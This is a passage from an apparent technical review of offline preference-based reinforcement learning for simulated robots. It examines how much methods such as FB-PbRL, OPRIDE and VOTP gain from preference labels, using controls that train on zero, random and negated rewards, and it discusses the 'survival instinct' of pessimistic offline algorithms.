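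These scores are weak evidence of how well FB-PbRL uses human judgement. Yang and colleagues found that the labels contradict the true reward in 60% of pairs for the first dataset and 55% for the second. A policy that followed such labels should do badly on the true reward. The good scores are probably due more to the recorded behaviour, which the added imitation term encourages the policy to copy.

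On the Meta-World task of pressing a button from above, FB-PbRL succeeded in 71.2% of trials with 200 human comparisons, and LiRE in 70.0%. Choi and colleagues had reported 90.7% for LiRE on what appears to be the same dataset, so the results may be close because LiRE was reproduced poorly.

### Missing places and missing features

FB-PbRL scored 6.2 on PointMass's bottom-right goal. In this task, a point starts in the top-left room of a four-room maze, and trajectories in the exploration log rarely reach the opposite corner. The pretraining data therefore contains few routes to the goal, and randomly drawn comparisons seldom include a clip of it.

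True rewards only partly solved the problem. They raised the score of frozen FB features from 6.2 to 236.1 (standard deviation 171.9), which suggests that the preferences had failed to identify the goal. That is still far below the 926.6 that FB-PbRL reached at the top-left goal, which suggests that the features and policy were poor in that corner too. More pretraining on the same log wouldn't add the missing routes.

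Yang and colleagues checked whether linear combinations of the frozen features could reproduce the true reward. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058 across the 16 tasks, which they call extremely low. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the largest value corresponds to a typical error of 0.24 per step. The smallest was for the bottom-right goal, where the policy failed. If almost no logged step earns a reward, predicting 0 everywhere also gives a tiny error, so this check can't detect features that miss a rare goal.

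Features can also leave out something that people value. In these experiments the backward features depend only on the state, so $B^\top z$ gives every action in a state the same reward. It can't express a preference for gentle motor commands unless their effect shows in the state, and it can't exactly represent the effort penalty in D4RL's walking tasks. Features of both state and action would remove that restriction, but they would still have to summarise everything in 50 or 100 numbers. Pretraining favours whatever best predicts where the robot will go, and the tilt of a cup on a shelf may add little to that prediction.

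Fine-tuning could add the tilt to the features, but only if the labels depend on it, and in the cup example they don't.

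## How much of the measured success comes from the labels

A policy can score well after relabelling even if the learned reward is worthless. Luu and colleagues trained a policy on D4RL's medium-expert walker data with every reward set to zero, and it scored 100.7, against 109.9 with the true reward. Yang and colleagues also used the walker's medium-expert data, with ten labels, to test OPRIDE, which scored 110.3 while its three competitors scored between 108.3 and 109.4. Such scores are weak evidence of whether a method learned the preferences, because a policy trained without any preferences comes close to them.

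### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies to test how much offline algorithms depend on the reward. They replaced each true reward with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They used five algorithms: IQL, CQL, two that are provably pessimistic (ATAC and PSPI), and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from the recorded history and a target return.

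On the hopping robot, ATAC policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the recorded behaviour and plain imitation, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards gave credit for this. On the walker's medium data, ATAC and PSPI again generally learned good policies from wrong rewards. IQL was less reliable, and CQL failed almost completely on the walker.

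Training with wrong rewards did worse on the medium-replay data for both robots. On most of the data for a two-legged running robot, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, it did no better than imitation. On that robot's expert data, however, all five algorithms reached expert level regardless of the reward.

For Meta-World, Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories for each of 15 tasks, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. ATAC and PSPI usually matched or beat imitation on goals that were not in the recordings, even when they were trained with wrong rewards.

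### Why staying near the data can be enough

Suppose a log holds 100 recordings of a delivery robot reaching a junction in a hospital. In 80 of them, the robot turned left towards stairs, so an operator stopped it after five steps and the recording ended. In the other 20, it turned right and reached the ward, and the recording continued. Every reward in the log is 0.

A pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to anything outside the recordings. If the lowest reward is −1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, that value is −100. Turning left then has a value of $0.99^5\times(-100)\approx-95$ and turning right has a value of 0, so the robot turns right, although an imitator would turn left 80% of the time. Even if each of the five steps towards the stairs were wrongly given a reward of 1, the value of turning left would rise only to about −90.

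If 95 of the 100 recordings had turned right instead, imitation alone would nearly always have taken the robot to the ward. Expert datasets are similar, because most of their trajectories already show the desired behaviour.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, whatever reward $\tilde r$ the log contains:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0,$$

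where $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the log could never contain that state and action, and 0 otherwise. They call this tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*. It leads to good behaviour if the data has a *positive bias*, meaning that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is also good under the true reward. Offline learning can then succeed if either the reward is right or the data is biased in the right direction, provided that the log covers what the best policy does.

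In the walking and hopping data, the bias comes from the length of the recordings. A fall ends the episode, so longer recordings tend to have higher returns. On Meta-World, successful recordings end sooner, which would bias the learner towards failure if it treated every ending as leading to an unknown state. But the data marks a success as a final state in which the robot can stay forever, and a failure as a recording that ran out of time. These markers give the learner information about the task, so a log without rewards can still contain a kind of label.

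More varied data can weaken the bias. If in some recordings the robot turned left at the junction and continued safely to a cafeteria, the log would cover both directions, and only the reward could determine which one the robot should choose. Li and colleagues explain the medium-replay results this way, and they warn that a diverse dataset can even hurt performance when no good reward is available. A larger, more varied unlabelled log therefore tends to make the result depend more on the few labels.

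### Which benchmarks need a reward

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* contained a simpler check two years before the work of Li and colleagues. Shin and colleagues trained policies on the true reward, on zeros, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, and also included a random baseline. They measured how much a task depends on its reward by

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max(\text{true}-\text{best control},\,0)}{|\text{true}|}\times100\%.$$

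If training with the true reward scores 80 and the best control scores 76, the degradation is only 5%, so the task is hardly useful for telling a good reward from a bad one. Many algorithms did surprisingly well without the true reward, so OPRL's main tests used tasks where a constant reward did clearly worse than the true one.

It is useful to test a constant average reward as well as a zero reward, because a positive constant acts as a bonus for staying upright when a fall ends the episode. A reward model with mostly positive outputs would give the same bonus, even if its labels contained nothing about falling.

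Luu and colleagues ran controls with IQL on all eight of their simulated datasets. The first four rows give normalised scores and the last four success rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Imitation | Zero | Random | Negated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.7 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 0.6 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 16.8 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.2 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 0.1 | 72.6 |
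| Walker, medium-expert | 100.4 | 100.7 | 69.7 | 20.9 | 109.9 |
| Open a door | 57.5 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 79.2 |
| Open a drawer | 61.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 39.1 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | 49.3 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 27.0 | 65.6 |

Zero reward and imitation give almost the same scores because of how IQL weights actions. If every reward is 0, then $Q=V=0$ solves IQL's equations, so every recorded action gets the weight $e^0=1$ and the policy copies them all equally. Most offline preference studies use IQL, so training with zero reward in those studies amounts to imitation. The survival theorem does not cover IQL.

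Random rewards beat zero rewards on three of the four locomotion datasets but on only one Meta-World task, by 2.2 points. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, which would act as a bonus for staying upright and account for this difference. The bonus doesn't explain the walker's medium-expert data, where random rewards lowered the score by 31 points. Negated rewards did worst everywhere, yet a policy trained to avoid opening the door still opened it in 39% of trials.

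### OPRIDE's controls

Yang and colleagues ran all three wrong rewards on seven of their 24 Meta-World tasks. Only 5% of the trajectories in each of these logs were competent. All of Li and colleagues' Meta-World data came from a scripted controller or a noisy copy of it, and Yang and colleagues credit their poorer data for OPRIDE's lead over the wrong rewards. The table adds two methods that used ten labels on the same tasks:

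| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
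| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 26.9 | 60.2 |

OPRIDE beat every wrong reward on every task. On sweep and coffee-push it led the best wrong reward by about 50 points, so the labels, or what OPRIDE did with them, clearly mattered. It led by less than 2 points on push and soccer, where its scores would look respectable without these controls. On push it scored 59.1, against 57.5 for zero reward, and on soccer it scored 45.4, against 44.0 for a policy trained on the opposite of the true reward.

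In a separate test, OPRIDE's score on Push rose from 50.9 with ten comparisons to 76.8 with twenty and 84.0 with a hundred. The trajectory dataset stayed the same, so this rise is good evidence that the method uses the labels.

OPRL and Preference Transformer each scored lower than the zero-reward control on six of the seven tasks. The controls and the ten-label methods appear to have used the same datasets, since the paper describes one procedure for producing all its Meta-World logs and reports identical OPRIDE scores alongside both groups.

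The controls may not have used the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE. Yang and colleagues write in the main text that the algorithm was the same, which would make it IQL, but in the appendix they write that they used the official code and settings from Li and colleagues' study. With IQL, zero reward should score about the same as imitation, but in the paper imitation scores 1.2 on push and 13.2 on hammer, while zero reward scores 57.5 and 38.1. A more pessimistic algorithm could produce that gap.

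So Preference Transformer's 41-point deficit against zero reward on push may not be entirely due to the learned reward. The same may be true of push-wall, where zero reward outscored the PDS penalty by more than 78 points. Whatever the cause, someone with this log could have discarded the ten labels, trained with zero reward, and obtained a better policy than either method produced on most of the tasks.

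### When a learned reward is worse than none

Luu and colleagues' controls can be compared more cleanly because they all used IQL. Over the four Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 51% with zero reward, 49% with random rewards and 34% with the true rewards negated. It was slightly lower, at 31%, with a reward model trained only on ten preference labels from a scripted teacher.

Random rewards did less damage, probably because their errors are independent. The value function averages over many steps, so most of the noise cancels. A reward model makes the same mistake at every similar step, and those errors add up. IQL's exponential weights can then magnify them, especially at $\beta=10$, which Luu and colleagues used on Meta-World.

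An untrained network would be a fairer random control for reward models. Like a trained network, it gives similar rewards to similar steps, so comparing the two would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of adding any smooth reward.

If a policy trained on the learned reward scores lower than one trained with zero reward, relabelling with that reward model removed more useful guidance than it added, and imitation would have been the better choice. The labels may still be correct, because the model may rank the ten labelled pairs perfectly and assign wrong rewards to most of the log.

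It therefore helps to measure each method from the zero-reward score upwards. On the walker's medium-expert data, the labels-only policy reached 94% of the true-reward score. But zero reward already reached 92%, so the labels closed only 29% of the remaining gap. Averaging the scores over all eight of Luu and colleagues' datasets gives:

| Method, ten labels | Share of the gap between zero and true reward |
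|---|---|
| Labels only | −9% |
| SURF | 13% |
| Flow-to-Better | 51% |
| LiRE | 75% |
| VOTP | 93% |

VOTP also beat both zero and random rewards on every one of the eight datasets. Imitating the log can't account for its results.

### Labels from a program

Most of these results rely on preference labels from a scripted teacher, which compares clips by their summed true reward, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes people do. The policy is usually scored on that same reward. These experiments test whether a method can recover a reward from comparisons when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for people.

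Scripted labels can also be less useful than human ones, which is why Luu and colleagues switched to human labels for the hopper's medium-replay data. They don't explain why the scripted labels failed there, but the survival bonus may be part of the reason. Suppose one 50-step clip shows steady hopping that earns 3 per step, and another shows a lunge that earns 3.5 per step and ends in a fall ten steps after the clip stops. The script labels the lunge as better because it earns 175 in the clip and the hopping earns 150. Over a full episode, the lunge earns 210, while steady hopping could earn 3,000. A person watching the clips can see that the lunging robot is about to fall and choose the steady hopping instead.

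However, their reference run, described as using scripted labels for all the unlabelled pairs, scored 91.3 on this same dataset. If scripted labels fail there in any quantity, that run should have failed too.

The switch also makes the average over datasets harder to interpret, because that average mixes two kinds of teacher. Luu and colleagues tested human labels on the other seven datasets, but only with VOTP. Apart from the hopper's medium-replay data and the Sawyer arm, their experiments don't show whether VOTP's lead over the labels-only baseline holds with human labels.

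Human labels cause a different problem, because the simulator still scores policies by the true reward. If people prefer a slow, careful gait and the true reward favours speed, a policy that follows their preferences scores lower. The pen experiments with FB-PbRL had this problem, as their human labels often contradicted the true reward. The Sawyer trials avoid it, since anyone can see whether the arm has lifted the banana. For tasks that depend on taste, people would have to compare the finished policies.

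### Beating the true reward

In several of these experiments, training with a learned reward produced a better policy than training with the true reward. On door-opening, the policy trained with VOTP succeeded in 84.0% of trials, and the one trained with the true reward succeeded in 79.2%. With standard deviations of 8.4 and 5.9 over five runs, that gap could be due to chance. The policy trained with true labels for all pairs reached 90.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so its lead over the true reward is less likely to be due to chance.

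Luu and colleagues conclude that reward models learned from preferences can be more effective than the true reward. They may be right, because on Meta-World the policy trains on a reward for each step but is scored on how often it succeeds, so a less accurate reward could still lead to more successes. The reward network also smooths the reward and, in their Meta-World experiments, keeps it between −1 and 1, which might make training easier.

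Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting the same network directly to the true reward and relabelling the log with its output. If a policy trained on that relabelled log also reached 90%, the gain would come from smoothing or rescaling rather than from the preferences.

In Li and colleagues' tests on the hopping robot, zero, random and negated rewards sometimes beat the true reward. Beating the true reward therefore does not by itself prove that a reward model is good. The true-reward score is also not an upper limit, because it is only what one offline algorithm achieved with that reward under one group of settings.

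### The controls a study needs

Five kinds of control would make it much easier to tell what the labels contributed:

- *Constant, random and negated rewards*, run with the same log and the same offline algorithm as the method. The constants should include the average of the learned reward, to reveal a hidden bonus for long episodes.
- *The labels-only baseline*, to show what pseudo-labels, penalties or pretraining add to an ordinary reward model.
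- *True labels for all the pairs.* If this run also does badly, the cause is the log, the reward model or the policy training, and better pseudo-labels won't help.
- *Human labels* for the baseline as well as for the new method.
- *Logs of varied quality*, from nearly random to expert, because a method may look useful only where imitation already works or only where it fails.

The three most recent methods cover these to different degrees:

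| Control | OPRIDE | VOTP | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewards | 7 of 24 Meta-World tasks | all 8 simulated datasets | preference loss switched off instead |
| Labels-only baseline | Preference Transformer | yes | OPRL |
| True labels for all pairs | tests with up to 100 labels | yes | true rewards for 10,000 steps |
| Human labels | five Atari games | all 8 datasets and the Sawyer arm | pen and button-pressing tasks |
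| Data quality | medium and medium-expert locomotion, one Meta-World recipe | two grades of locomotion data | exploratory logs, two pen datasets |

VOTP has the fullest set of comparisons. OPRIDE's tables contain no score for the true reward, so readers can't tell how much of the possible gain it achieved. Like Shin and colleagues, Choi and colleagues tested their method on tasks where a constant reward did poorly.

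Yang and colleagues, who developed FB-PbRL, chose the DeepMind Control Suite to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL, and their exploratory logs contain little for an imitator to copy. On a walker task and a quadruped task, FB-PbRL did worse with the preference loss weighted at zero than with any positive weight they tried.

Opposite tasks provide another check on how much the labels contribute. From a single log for the cheetah robot, FB-PbRL learned to walk forwards with a score of 920.3 and backwards with a score of 983.3. No single behaviour could do both, so the difference must come from the labels. Researchers with only one task could get similar evidence by reversing every label and rerunning the whole method. If the score hardly changes, the labels contributed little.
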